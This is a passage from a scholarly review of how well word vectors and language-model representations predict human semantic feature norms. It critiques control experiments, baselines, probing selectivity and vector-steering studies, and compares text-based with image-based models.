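FastText, like GloVe, is static. For DeBERTa, an encoder, and Gemma, a decoder, the researchers averaged a word's vectors over ten sentences and several layers. GloVe and Gemma differ by more than ten points, whereas GloVe and BERT nearly tied on the original McRae norms. This fits the idea that gaps in the norms had hidden real differences between vectors.

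The comparison with BERT-base doesn't prove this, because much else changed. Gemma is larger and learned from far more text, and its test used more words and left out the rare features. GPT-4o also supplied both the answers and the ten sentences for each word. If language models make the same mistakes about objects, Gemma's vectors would score higher for matching GPT-4o's answers even where people would disagree with them. However, SigLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, scored 50.1 from photographs of the objects, so a high score does not require vectors made from text.

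Norms in which people supplied all the answers provide a better check. Oneata and colleagues also predicted the Binder ratings for the 155 words that name objects in their list. The typical error was 0.89 rating points with GloVe, 0.68 with DeBERTa and 0.67 with Gemma, so the newer models clearly beat GloVe here too. GPT-4o had no part in these ratings, though it still wrote the sentences. Chronis and colleagues' neural network also did better on the Binder norms with BERT than with GloVe. With one vector per word, its squared error was 0.88 with BERT and 1.14 with GloVe. But newer vectors don't help with every mapping. Label propagation on the same norms did slightly worse with five BERT vectors per word (0.96) than with GloVe (0.89).

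Work on larger models also finds close agreement with human ratings. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) projected vectors for 360 words onto 32 scales, such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly, and found that the positions correlated highly with people's ratings. When two scales pointed in similar directions in the model, people's ratings on them tended to correlate. But ratings on 32 broad scales are much easier to predict than a list of 2,526 features, so these results can't show how well the same models would predict specific features, such as a jar having a lid.

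## Whether good predictions show that the vectors contain the features

If a mapping correctly predicts *has fur* for animals outside its training data, this could support any of three claims. The feature is *decodable* if a mapping fitted to some words predicts it for others better than a baseline that ignores the vectors. It is *encoded*, in a strict sense, if the vectors contain information specific to fur, not just information about correlated features such as being a mammal. It is *used* if the model's output depends on it, so that changing the part of the vector for *cat* that represents fur would change the model's answers about fur.

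Held-out scores directly show only how well a mapping predicts the norms on new data. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that researchers have also treated these scores as evidence that the vectors contain the features. To test that inference, they repeated the usual experiment with deliberately corrupted norms. If a mapping scores well on features that the vectors can't contain, a good score on real features doesn't show that the vectors contain those either.

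### The control experiments

All the scores below come from PLSR on held-out words. In every row but the second, the input is BERT's layer 0 vectors.

| What the mapping had to predict | McRae, F1@10 | Buchanan, F1@10 | Binder, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real norms | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| The real norms, from the norms themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| A table filled with random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
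| Randomly assigned features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| McRae with scrambled category labels | 0.23 | | |
| Scores computed from word lengths | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The second row is meant as a ceiling, because the mapping receives a word's true features as input and has to output the same features.

For the random assignment, Herasimchyk and colleagues gave a word with four listed features four randomly chosen ones instead, each with a value of 1. Unlike the table of random numbers, the result is as sparse as the original norms. For the category test, they used McRae's annotations, which mark features such as *bird*, *animal* and *scavenger* for *raven* as categories. They replaced these features with random other categories, so that a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building, and left all other features unchanged. For the last row, they replaced every value with the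 difference in number of letters between the word and the feature's name.

Neural networks gave almost the same results, with scores of 0.11, 0.06 and 0.33 for the randomly assigned features. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mostly on the ceiling and the shape of the data, and that the mapping recovers how similar words are but not their individual features. Several of the numbers have simpler explanations, so each step of this argument needs checking.

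### Why the ceiling is so low

A mapping that receives the answers as its input should get nearly everything right. On the McRae norms, it got about three of its top ten predictions right. (The average word has 13.4 listed features, and for such a word an F1@10 of 0.27 means 3.2 correct predictions.)

Part of the reason is that no mapping can learn a feature that belongs to only one word. But such features make up less than a quarter of the nonzero cells, or about three of the 13 for an average word. The other ten are enough to fill the top ten, and a mapping that predicted them all would score about 0.85.

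The main reason must be that PLSR passes its whole input through a few shared dimensions, presumably the same 25 that Herasimchyk and colleagues used for BERT. These dimensions mostly reflect broad categories, so many of a word's features are lost even when they are part of the input. The 0.27 therefore measures how much of the McRae norms a narrow linear mapping can learn from about 490 words, not the limit of feature prediction.

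If the ceiling is understood this way, the small gap between 0.25 and 0.27 seems to be evidence for an overlap between the vectors and the features rather than against it. Under this mapping, BERT's vectors are nearly as informative about a word's listed features as the features themselves, though only for the broad distinctions that 25 dimensions can capture.

The ceilings do support another of the group's conclusions, that BERT doesn't necessarily represent McRae's features better than Buchanan's. McRae's score is higher (0.25 against 0.18), but its ceiling is also higher.

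Herasimchyk and colleagues computed another ceiling by filling the Binder table with random numbers and predicting the table from itself, which gave a correlation of 0.52. This correlation can arise without any structure in the numbers, because the input already contains the values being predicted. A mapping with 20 dimensions can copy roughly 20/62 of the variation in 62 unrelated columns, which alone gives a correlation of about √(20/62) = 0.57. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead take the result to mean that even random numbers have some learnable structure in a small dataset.

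### Random features should have been harder to predict

The most striking result is that BERT's vectors seem to predict randomly assigned features. A short calculation shows how surprising this is. Someone who blindly names ten of the 2,526 McRae features for a word with 13.4 of them gets

10 × 13.4 / 2,526 = 0.05

right on average, for an F1@10 of about 0.005. If every feature was equally likely to be drawn and each word's draw was independent, no mapping could do better on held-out words, because the training words would contain no information about them. Yet the reported score is 0.10, or about 1.2 correct predictions out of ten, which is more than 20 times as many.

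So something about the assignment must have been predictable, most likely how common each feature is. The paper describes the draw as "random features out of all possible features", which suggests that each feature was equally likely to be drawn. But if the program drew from the list of 7,259 word-feature pairs instead of the list of 2,526 distinct features, *made of metal* would have come up about as often as in the real norms. A mapping could then score by predicting the same ten common features for every word. To reach 0.10, those features would need to apply to 12 percent of the words on average, or about 63 of 541, which is plausible for the most common McRae features.

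The group's results with neighbourhood accuracy, which checks whether the predicted features give a word the right ten neighbours, support the same conclusion. With randomly assigned features, the score was 0.19 on McRae and Binder and 0.02 on Buchanan. Both scores are what guessing would give if the neighbours came only from the tenth of the words being tested. Each word would then have about 53 possible neighbours in McRae and about 443 in Buchanan, giving 10/53 = 0.19 and 10/443 = 0.02. The match is so close that the score was very probably computed this way. The mapping had therefore learned nothing about which word had which random features, and its F1@10 must come from something that is the same for all words.

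If so, the 0.10 serves as a useful frequency baseline. With the real norms, the mapping gets about 2.9 of ten predictions right. Frequency alone accounts for about 1.2 of these, and the other 1.7 depend on the word's vector. It is therefore wrong to say that Herasimchyk and colleagues found random features to be predictable.

No independent group appears to have published a reply. In January 2026, Abdelhalim and colleagues, from the same group, reported the same numbers again and made stronger claims about them. They write that shuffled features scored nearly as well as real ones, but their table lists scores of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.30 for shuffled features against 0.25, 0.18 and 0.74 for real ones. They also call the neighbourhood accuracy of shuffled features competitive, although it is no better than guessing.

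### What the category scramble changed

Scrambling the categories lowered the McRae score only from 0.25 to 0.23. Herasimchyk and colleagues expected a large drop, because a thing's category is basic to reasoning about it and word vectors are known to reflect categories.

The expected drop depends on how many entries the scramble changed. If the average word had three category labels, as *raven* does, the scramble would have changed about 22 percent of all entries. If the average were one label, it would have changed about 7 percent. The true share is probably closer to 7 percent, because few things have as many labels as a raven. The score fell by 8 percent (between 4 and 12 percent, allowing for rounding), which is roughly what one would expect from changing that many entries.

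The other features in the row also remain as predictable as before. A raven labelled as a building still has its wings, its colour and all its other features, and the vector of *raven* still resembles those of other birds that share them. When the mapping fails to predict a label, the next-ranked feature moves up into the top ten and may well be correct.

A better test would score only the category labels, before and after the scramble. If the mapping predicted the real labels well but the random ones no better than guessing from their frequencies, it would be sensitive to the category knowledge it supposedly ignores. Herasimchyk and colleagues report only the score over all features, so their experiment can't show whether it is.

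### Ranking features by the length of their names

On the Binder norms, the word-length scores look almost as predictable as real human ratings, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.74. (The text of the paper gives 0.73, but in its table that is the score for predicting the length scores from themselves.) Four of the Binder features are enough to show how this can happen:

| Word | *Sad* (3 letters) | *Harm* (4) | *Unpleasant* (10) | *Consequential* (13) |
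|---|---|---|---|---|
| *song* (4 letters) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| *chair* (5) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| *semester* (8) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

A predictor that ignores the word could always rank *Consequential* first, then *Unpleasant*, *Sad* and *Harm*. This ranking is perfect for *song*, *chair* and any other word of four to six letters, because long feature names differ more in length from most words than short ones do. For *semester*, the correlation is only 0.21. The average over the three words is 0.74, so a predictor can achieve a high correlation without any information about the word. BERT's score on the real ratings is also 0.74, but this is a coincidence.

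The average profile, in which some features have higher values than others for most words, is a better explanation for the high score than tied values. Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that the score comes from the many features with tied values, but ties don't by themselves raise a rank correlation.

The same could be true of the real ratings, so 0.74 should be compared with the score of a predictor that gives every word the average rating of each feature. The group's only standard baseline replaces all ratings with random numbers, which removes the average profile along with everything else. Chronis and colleagues, whose setup the group reproduced, measured squared error on Binder and don't report this comparison either.

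The score of 0.30 for shuffled Binder norms is a hint about whether good predictions show that the vectors contain the features. The description of the shuffle makes sense only for sparse norms, so it is unclear how the Binder ratings were shuffled. If each feature's ratings were exchanged among the words, every feature kept its average, and predicting the average profile for every word would score roughly 0.30.

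Turton and colleagues provide better evidence because they scored each feature separately across words. A predictor that gave every word that feature's average rating would get an R² of zero on this test, and BERT-large got 0.68. Predictions of real Binder ratings therefore contain a lot of information about individual words, and the word-length test discredits only one way of scoring the mapping, not the mapping itself.

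The test also relies on word length being meaningless, which is not quite true. Common words tend to be short, and BERT splits many long words into pieces, so its vectors probably carry some information about length. The length scores had a neighbourhood accuracy of 0.30 on Binder, clearly above the 0.19 from guessing.

### Similar words or shared features

Neighbourhood accuracy separates real from spoiled norms better than the other scores do, and the group bases its main conclusion on it. The values in the column for guessing depend on the earlier assumption that neighbours come from the tested tenth of the words.

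| Norms | Guessing | Random features | Word lengths | Real norms | Real norms from themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Buchanan | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Binder | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

On all three datasets, BERT's vectors cover between half and three fifths of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. These results are more consistent than those from F1 and Spearman, but the measure isn't flawless. When the group used a neural network on McRae, the length scores reached 0.33 and the real norms only 0.36.

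Herasimchyk and colleagues then argue that vectors can recover similarities without recovering features. Two words can be similar for many reasons, and we can't tell which from the size of the cosine. If someone replaced *has fur* with *has scales* throughout the McRae norms, *cat* and *dog* would be exactly as similar as before. They suspect that vectors and norms have a common cause, since things of the same kind share many features and their names appear in similar sentences.

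This is the strongest part of their case, and results from outside their paper support it. Johns and Jones's weighted sum, which uses the same similarities for every feature, did slightly better than linear PLSR on the McRae norms. A mapping can therefore reach the usual scores without finding a direction for fur in the vectors.

Neighbourhood accuracy doesn't measure individual features, so it can't show that the vectors lack them. It would help to examine features one at a time, as Oneata and colleagues do with a separate classifier for each. Their scoring gives no credit to a predictor that treats every word alike.

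They still warn that a classifier may learn something that occurs with the feature instead of the feature itself. Everything that tastes sweet in their data is food, and everything that eats grass is an animal, so a classifier can predict these features fairly well from category alone. For each feature, they calculated how concentrated the things that have it are in a single category, and correlated this with how well the feature was predicted. The correlation was 0.54 for the language model Gemma and 0.56 for GloVe. This concentration therefore accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in how well features are predicted, which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained.

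Features that cut across categories are more informative. Knives and tigers are both dangerous but have little else in common, and most kitchen equipment and many animals are harmless. Oneata and colleagues cite Sommerauer and Fokkens, who found that word vectors also reliably encode *is dangerous*. A stricter test would be to train and evaluate within one category, for example by predicting which birds can't fly, so that knowing something is a bird wouldn't help.

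Oneata and colleagues also ran photographs of the objects through an untrained copy of the image model SigLIP, with its weights still at their random starting values. Its vectors scored 15.4 points above chance, compared with 50.1 for the trained model. Even a random network preserves some of what is in its input, such as the colours in a picture, and a classifier can pick that up. So a classifier can decode a feature from a model's vectors even if the model never learned anything about that feature.

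### Control tasks

Researchers who study grammar in language models met the same problem several years earlier, when training small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from its vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors lose no information, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. In that weak sense, a vector that only identifies the word *cat* contains every feature of cats, because a probe could learn to link the word to those features.

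Their remedy is to give the probe a second task that it can only memorise. In the control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The difference between the accuracy on the real task and on the control task is the probe's *selectivity*. (Tikhomirova and Wulff's score, which subtracts the result for shuffled ratings, applies the same idea to regression.) With vectors from the model ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found:

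| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising words, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the vectors contain the features. Cutting it down to ten hidden units made it more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such networks, mostly failed to make it more selective.

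Selectivity can also change which vectors look best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because it makes the word itself easier to recognise.

Memorising helps in these experiments because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. In feature prediction that share is zero because the tests use held-out words. A mapping therefore can't predict these words' features correctly by memorising them, though overfitting can still make its predictions worse.

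*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as too unlike real language and describes the best model for one. The model looks up the label of every word it has seen and guesses the most common label for any other word. With feature norms, it would list the most common features for every held-out McRae word. The Hamburg group's random assignment is in effect a control task, so a score above blind guessing on it shows only that some features were more common than others.

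A fair control task would explicitly preserve how often each feature occurs. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021), which predicts many grammatical features at once, does this in its control task. If a feature applies to 4 of 100 words in the training data, the task assigns it to any word with probability 0.04. Using the same method on the McRae norms would give an interpretable control score, and the amount by which the score on the real norms exceeds it would measure what the vectors add.

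Selectivity also has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model, so selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. A mapping that predicts *has fur* through *is a mammal* would also be highly selective, because random labels break the link with mammals as thoroughly as the link with fur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far for feature norms when it takes high selectivity to mean that the vectors genuinely encode the property.

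To test whether similarity between words is enough to explain the scores, the fake features would have to be shared by similar words. A researcher could pick a word at random, give a fake feature to that word and its 20 nearest neighbours in GloVe, and try to predict the feature from BERT's vectors. If real features that apply to 21 words were no easier to predict than many fake features made this way, similarity would be enough to explain the scores. If they were clearly easier, the vectors would have to contain something more specific.

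### Changing the vectors

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information that the mapping finds. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* that causal interpretations of language models often go beyond the evidence. They recommend Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which distinguishes observing that two things go together from changing one to see what happens. Predicting features from vectors is observation, so testing whether the model uses the features requires changing the vectors.

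In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) changed the input vectors of words in three Gemma 3 models and measured how the models' answers changed. They built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, by averaging the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites. They then shifted a word's vector along one direction by 35 percent of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model about another scale. For example, they moved *winter* towards *beautiful* and asked whether the model associated winter more with *kind* or with *cruel*. The shift changed the answers on other scales too, and the change was larger when the two directions were more closely aligned. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the change averaged about 10 percentage points.

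Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the experiment on their 32 scales in the middle layers of Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They changed the vector w of a word to

w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ f

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and f is a direction of length 1, for example from *ugly* to *beautiful*. They made the change only at the positions of the word itself, which occurs twice in the prompt. The model's answer comes later, so the change could affect it only through the way the model processes the word. For each direction, they measured how the probabilities of the two possible answers shifted on the 31 other scales, and they repeated this with the direction reversed.

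Moving *piano* towards *beautiful*, for instance, makes the model more likely to call it soft. As in the earlier experiment, the cosine between two directions strongly predicted the size and sign of such side effects. Directions at nearly right angles had little effect on each other. The shift is therefore unlikely to have merely disturbed the model, because the effects of a general disturbance would not be expected to match the cosines. In the larger model, all effects, including the intended ones, were about ten times smaller. Kozlowski and Boutyline take this to mean that the larger model is harder to steer in general, not that its scales are more independent. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

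Unlike held-out scores, these experiments show that shifting a word's vector along a direction on which words' positions match human ratings changes the model's answers about that word, so the model uses this information for broad scales like these. But shifting a vector by a third of its length is a large change and may produce vectors that never occur when the model reads ordinary text. The experiments therefore show that the model can respond to these directions, but not how much its normal answers depend on them.

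The side effects also make it hard to say exactly what the model is using. If a shift towards *beautiful* also makes a piano softer, the model doesn't represent the two features separately. This may accurately reflect how people think, since human ratings on these scales are correlated as well. But it means that successful steering along a direction doesn't prove that the direction represents only one feature. Herasimchyk and colleagues raise the same difficulty about prediction.

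Neither experiment involved specific features like those in the McRae norms. To test *has fur*, a researcher could shift the vector of *truck* in the direction given by the regression weights for that feature, then ask the model whether a truck has fur. The researcher should also ask whether a truck breathes, has legs or gives birth. If the shift raised the probability of a yes just as much for those questions, the regression would have found a direction for animals rather than for fur.

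## Which kinds of features are predicted well and badly

An average score hides large differences between features. A mapping may predict *is a mammal* almost perfectly and *is curved* hardly at all from the same vectors. Most comparisons have found that category membership is the easiest kind of feature to predict. The ranking of the other kinds is less settled because it depends on the norms, the vectors and, more than one might expect, the choice of scoring metric.

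### Categories, uses and appearances

In 2015, Rubinstein and colleagues compared how well static vectors predict features that name a category, such as *is an animal*, and features that describe an attribute, such as *is yellow*. According to Rosenfeld and Erk, they trained linear support vector machines on a small part of the McRae norms. The vectors predicted category features more accurately than attribute features, and Oneata and colleagues found the same ten years later with a wider range of models.

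Collell and Moens (2016) compared word vectors with vectors from image models, and later papers describe their result differently. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, emphasise that the word vectors failed to predict many visual features and that image vectors helped. Oneata and colleagues emphasise that the two sources differed only slightly across kinds of feature.

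Lucy and Gauthier used the McRae norms to form a hypothesis and tested it on 597 words from the CSLB norms. They trained a logistic regression for each feature shared by at least five words and computed its F1 score. They compared the median score of features describing categories and uses (*is a tool*, *is eaten*) with that of perceptual features (*has whiskers*, *is juicy*).

| Vectors | Training text | Advantage of categories and uses, in F1 points (95% interval) |
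|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 840 billion words from the web | 8 to 24 |
| word2vec | 100 billion words of news | 7 to 21 |
| GloVe | 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news | −1 to 16 |

Features describing an object's uses scored far below perceptual features with the smallest training text, and had a clear advantage only with the larger collections. The absolute scores also need some caution because the paper does not make clear whether they come from held-out words.

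Scores vary more within each type of feature than between types. Among visual features, *has whiskers* and *has a shell* scored above 50, while *is triangular* and *is curved* scored below 50. Among categories, *is a boat* and *is seafood* scored above 50, while *is a home* and *is an ingredient* scored below 50. Only a few kinds of animal have whiskers, so a vector that identifies the kind is enough to predict them, whereas triangular things have little else in common. How well a feature is predicted may therefore depend more on whether it follows from a thing's kind than on whether people perceive it with their senses. This explanation fits Oneata and colleagues' finding that features concentrated in one category are easier to predict.

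Features labeled encyclopedic in the CSLB norms had the lowest median with all three sets of vectors. Lucy and Gauthier left them out of the formal test because the label is too broad, covering both background knowledge, such as *is found on farms*, and simple descriptions, such as *is fresh* and *is scary*.

### From vision to social life

The Binder norms allow a comparison of features that doesn't depend on what people happen to mention. In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, Utsumi (2018) predicted the norms' ratings from six sets of static vectors, produced by training skip-gram, GloVe and compressed counts separately on Wikipedia and on a collection of contemporary American English. The ratings for each of the 535 words were predicted with a mapping fitted to the other 534. Each feature's score was the Spearman correlation between its predicted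 and real ratings across the words.

The best combination, skip-gram vectors from the American texts with a neural network as the mapping, reached an average of 0.63, and the weakest reached 0.43, but the features ranked in much the same order in every combination. Features for causes, thinking, social life and attention mostly scored above 0.7 with the best combination. Features for space, time, movement and the senses generally scored lower, and taste scored lowest, but *Vision*, *Pattern*, *Shape*, *Texture* and *Sound* scored about as high as the abstract features.

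*Shape* can score well here although *is triangular* scored badly in Lucy and Gauthier's test, because Binder's participants rated how strongly they associate a word with shape in general. A mapping can predict much of that rating by separating names of objects from words such as *irony*, without any information about which shape an object has. High scores on the Binder features therefore don't show that a vector contains the specific perceptual details found in the McRae norms.

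Emotion scored lower than social life and thinking, which surprised Utsumi, since programs that use word vectors are good at detecting whether a text is positive or negative. Utsumi suggests that people learn the emotional side of meaning more from experience than from language. *Pleasant* and *Happy* were also hard to predict in Oneata and colleagues' test on 155 object names, while *Angry* was the easiest feature. But they measured the error in rating points, and few objects have anything to do with anger, so a mapping can get a small error on *Angry* by predicting a low rating for everything.

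Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to the contextual models ELMo and BERT in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*. They also identified the Binder features that mattered most for each of the practical tasks they studied, such as separating living from non-living things. Vectors that encoded those features better also tended to do better on the task. A breakdown by kind of feature can therefore help explain where a set of vectors succeeds or fails, which an average over all 65 features can't do.

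### Why taste comes out both best and worst

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how well taste can be predicted. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) asked Mandarin speakers to rate words from 0 to 5 on eleven kinds of bodily experience: the five senses, sensations inside the body, and movements of five body parts. The researchers then predicted the ratings of 2,859 words from static word vectors with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. On held-out words, the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings averaged 0.62, and was highest for vision (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39).

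In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) predicted the Lancaster norms, English ratings of the same eleven kinds of experience, using 34,110 words and phrases. Among the six kinds of perception, squared error was lowest for taste and smell and highest for vision and hearing. They conclude that texts capture taste and smell well.

Much of this contradiction comes from how people rate taste. In Chen and colleagues' norms, more than 80 percent of the words have a taste rating below 1, because most words have nothing to do with taste. When ratings vary this little, even a baseline that predicts the average rating for every word has a small error. Its squared error would be 0.52 for taste and 0.89 for vision. Raw errors therefore show which sense the vectors capture better only when each is compared with the baseline error for the same sense.

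The same skew limits the rank correlation. If the ratings of the lower 80 percent of words differed only by chance, a mapping that placed the other 20 percent at the top in the right order would reach a correlation of only 0.49, because nothing could predict the order of the rest. Low ratings are unlikely to be pure noise, so the real limit is probably somewhat higher. Even so, 0.39 is much better than it seems beside the 0.78 for vision.

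Chen and colleagues noticed that R² for taste was fairly high although the rank correlation was low. This may be because the vectors separate food from everything else quite well, which is enough for a good R², while the order of the tasteless words is mostly noise. For *breakfast*, people rated taste 4.5 and the regression predicted 3.0. For *longing*, the values were 0.55 and 0.48. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the vectors carry only a weak signal for taste, so the penalty in ridge regression pushed the predictions towards the average and blurred their order. This seems less likely, because a weak signal should lower R² as well.

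Scores for yes-or-no features support this explanation. In Oneata and colleagues' completed McRae norms, taste features were among the easiest to predict, along with categories and features of movement. With these norms, a classifier only has to separate things that taste sweet from things that don't. The skew may also partly explain why taste came last in Utsumi's study, which used rank correlation too.

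Chen and colleagues' ratings have an average correlation of 0.62 with their regression's predictions, and the same average correlation with other people's ratings from an earlier set of Chinese norms for 664 nouns. The two averages come from different sets of words, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the predictions are much further from the ratings than a second group of people's ratings would be.

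### Verbs, and features that only some members have

Rosenfeld and Erk's best method reached a MAP of 0.439 on the nouns in the Vinson and Vigliocco norms and 0.339 on the verbs. Utsumi likewise found that words for many kinds of actions and properties were hard to predict, while words for people, food, vehicles and musical instruments were easier.

Sharing a vector with a noun may make the features of verbs such as *chirp* harder to predict, but probably not by much, since separating the parts of speech only slightly improved Xue and colleagues' results for verb similarity. The norms could matter more, since no method is likely to predict many of the answers that only one participant gave, such as *summer* for *chirp*. The features of nouns may also recur across more words, which would raise the score of a mapping that always names the most common features. Without separate baselines for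 nouns and verbs, the difference of 0.1 doesn't show how much worse the vectors represent verbs.

Feature norms also mix features that hold for a whole category with features that hold for only some of its members. All guitars are musical instruments, but only some are electric. Production frequency doesn't capture this difference, since many people may mention that guitars can be electric.

In 2015, Herbelot and Vecchi added new judgments to the McRae norms. Three English speakers judged whether *no*, *few*, *some*, *most* or *all* members of a category have each feature listed for it. Herbelot and Vecchi then used partial least squares regression (PLSR) to test how well word vectors predict the proportion of members that have a feature.

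These labels affect which inferences are valid. If all dolphins are intelligent but only some are friendly, a sentence about a dolphin implies the same sentence about an intelligent dolphin, but not about a friendly one. Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, tested BERT on the features and the quantifiers and found that it had only marginal knowledge of either. They also used 5,560 sentence pairs in which the second sentence adds an adjective to a noun in the first, and people had judged whether the first implies the second. After training on this task, BERT did better than earlier methods, so its poor results on the norms don't mean that it lacks all the information needed for such inferences.

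Some features describe how members of a category vary. In Oneata and colleagues' study, every model, whether it used text or images, predicted *different sizes* worst. They point out that this feature belongs to the concept as a whole and not to any single example. Averaging the vectors of many sentences or photographs may make it even harder to predict, because averaging removes information about how much the examples differ.

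### Text against photographs

If text leaves out how things look, models trained on images should predict visual features better and other features worse. Oneata and colleagues tested this by averaging each image model's vectors for several photographs of an object and training the same kind of classifier on these averages as on word vectors. DINOv2, an image model trained on 142 million photographs without labels or captions, scored 44.5 F1 points above chance, compared with 39.1 for GloVe and 49.8 for the language model Gemma.

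Image models outperformed static word vectors on visual features, and also on what things are used for and encyclopedic facts, where one would expect text to help more. The following scores for single features show how similar the results can be. Swin-V2 learned from images alone, according to the paper, and CLIP learned to match images with their captions.

| Feature | Swin-V2, photographs | CLIP, photographs | CLIP, words | Gemma, words |
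|---|---|---|---|---|
| has four legs | 78.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| made of wood | 46.1 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 44.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |

Photographs don't show taste, so the classifiers probably predict *tastes sweet* from the fact that the object is food. Photographs also show objects in their usual surroundings, much as sentences place words among their usual neighbours, and this can mislead a classifier. With both image models, the classifier predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because tablecloths usually appear on tables. With all four sets of vectors, it predicted that a kangaroo has four legs. That is a reasonable prediction for a mammal, but it counts as a mistake according to GPT-4o, which supplied the labels.

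Features that were hard to predict from text were usually hard to predict from photographs too. Scores for individual features correlated strongly across all the better models, and most strongly between models of the same type. A lack of visual experience therefore can't be the main reason some features are so much harder to predict than others. On the Binder ratings, text did slightly better than images. The typical error was 0.67 points with Gemma and 0.71 with SigLIP, the best image model.

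Studies that ask a chatbot for ratings, instead of fitting a mapping to its vectors, find a larger gap between the senses and other kinds of meaning. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings of about 4,442 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. For each model and dimension, they tested whether the model agreed less with individual people than people agree with one another. They found no significant shortfall in the following cases:

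| Dimensions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 non-sensory, such as emotional arousal | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 sensory | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of bodily movement | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that they agreed with people better than text-only models did on visual dimensions and related ones, such as how easily a word evokes a mental image. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, but an improvement concentrated in visual dimensions is some evidence that images helped. Images were clearly not enough, since Gemini fell short of human agreement on every sensory and movement dimension.

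When Xu and colleagues compared how models and people arrange words by similarity, only the two OpenAI models did worse on movement than on the senses. The Google models did about equally badly on both. The often repeated finding that models do best on abstract meaning, worse on the senses and worst on movement is therefore less general than the paper's summary suggests.

### Features that models contain but don't express

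A model can give poor ratings even if its vectors contain the relevant information. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for ratings of the same eleven kinds of bodily experience. Its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with the human ratings, even though the model also accepts images. Chen and colleagues reached 0.78 for vision with a regression on static vectors, although they used different words in another language.

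Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings of 2,358 English words. On the test words, its correlations rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven kinds of experience. The correlation for taste rose from 0.36 to only 0.56, which the researchers also attribute to the narrow range of taste ratings. The training ratings can't teach the model what hundreds of other words mean, so most of the information about the test words must already have been in the model. Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, even for bodily movement, which the Dutch ratings didn't cover. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less. So the extra training seems mainly to help the model use information it already had to rate words.

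*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports a similar difference between two tasks for 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When the models listed properties of 293 abstract nouns, they gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer feelings and other inner states. Across nouns, the share of each kind of property in the best model's lists had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human share, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. When the models rated nouns on given dimensions such as colour and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, against a ceiling of 0.89. Larger models gave better ratings but not more human-like lists.

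Chlapanis and colleagues also used *sparse autoencoders* to look for these dimensions inside two Gemma 3 models. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's internal vector from a few active components out of a very large set. Researchers often call these components features too, but nobody chooses their meanings in advance. The team first selected components that were active just before the model would produce nouns of a certain kind, such as social ones. They then recorded how active these components were when the model was asked for a noun's properties, and compared this activity with people's ratings.

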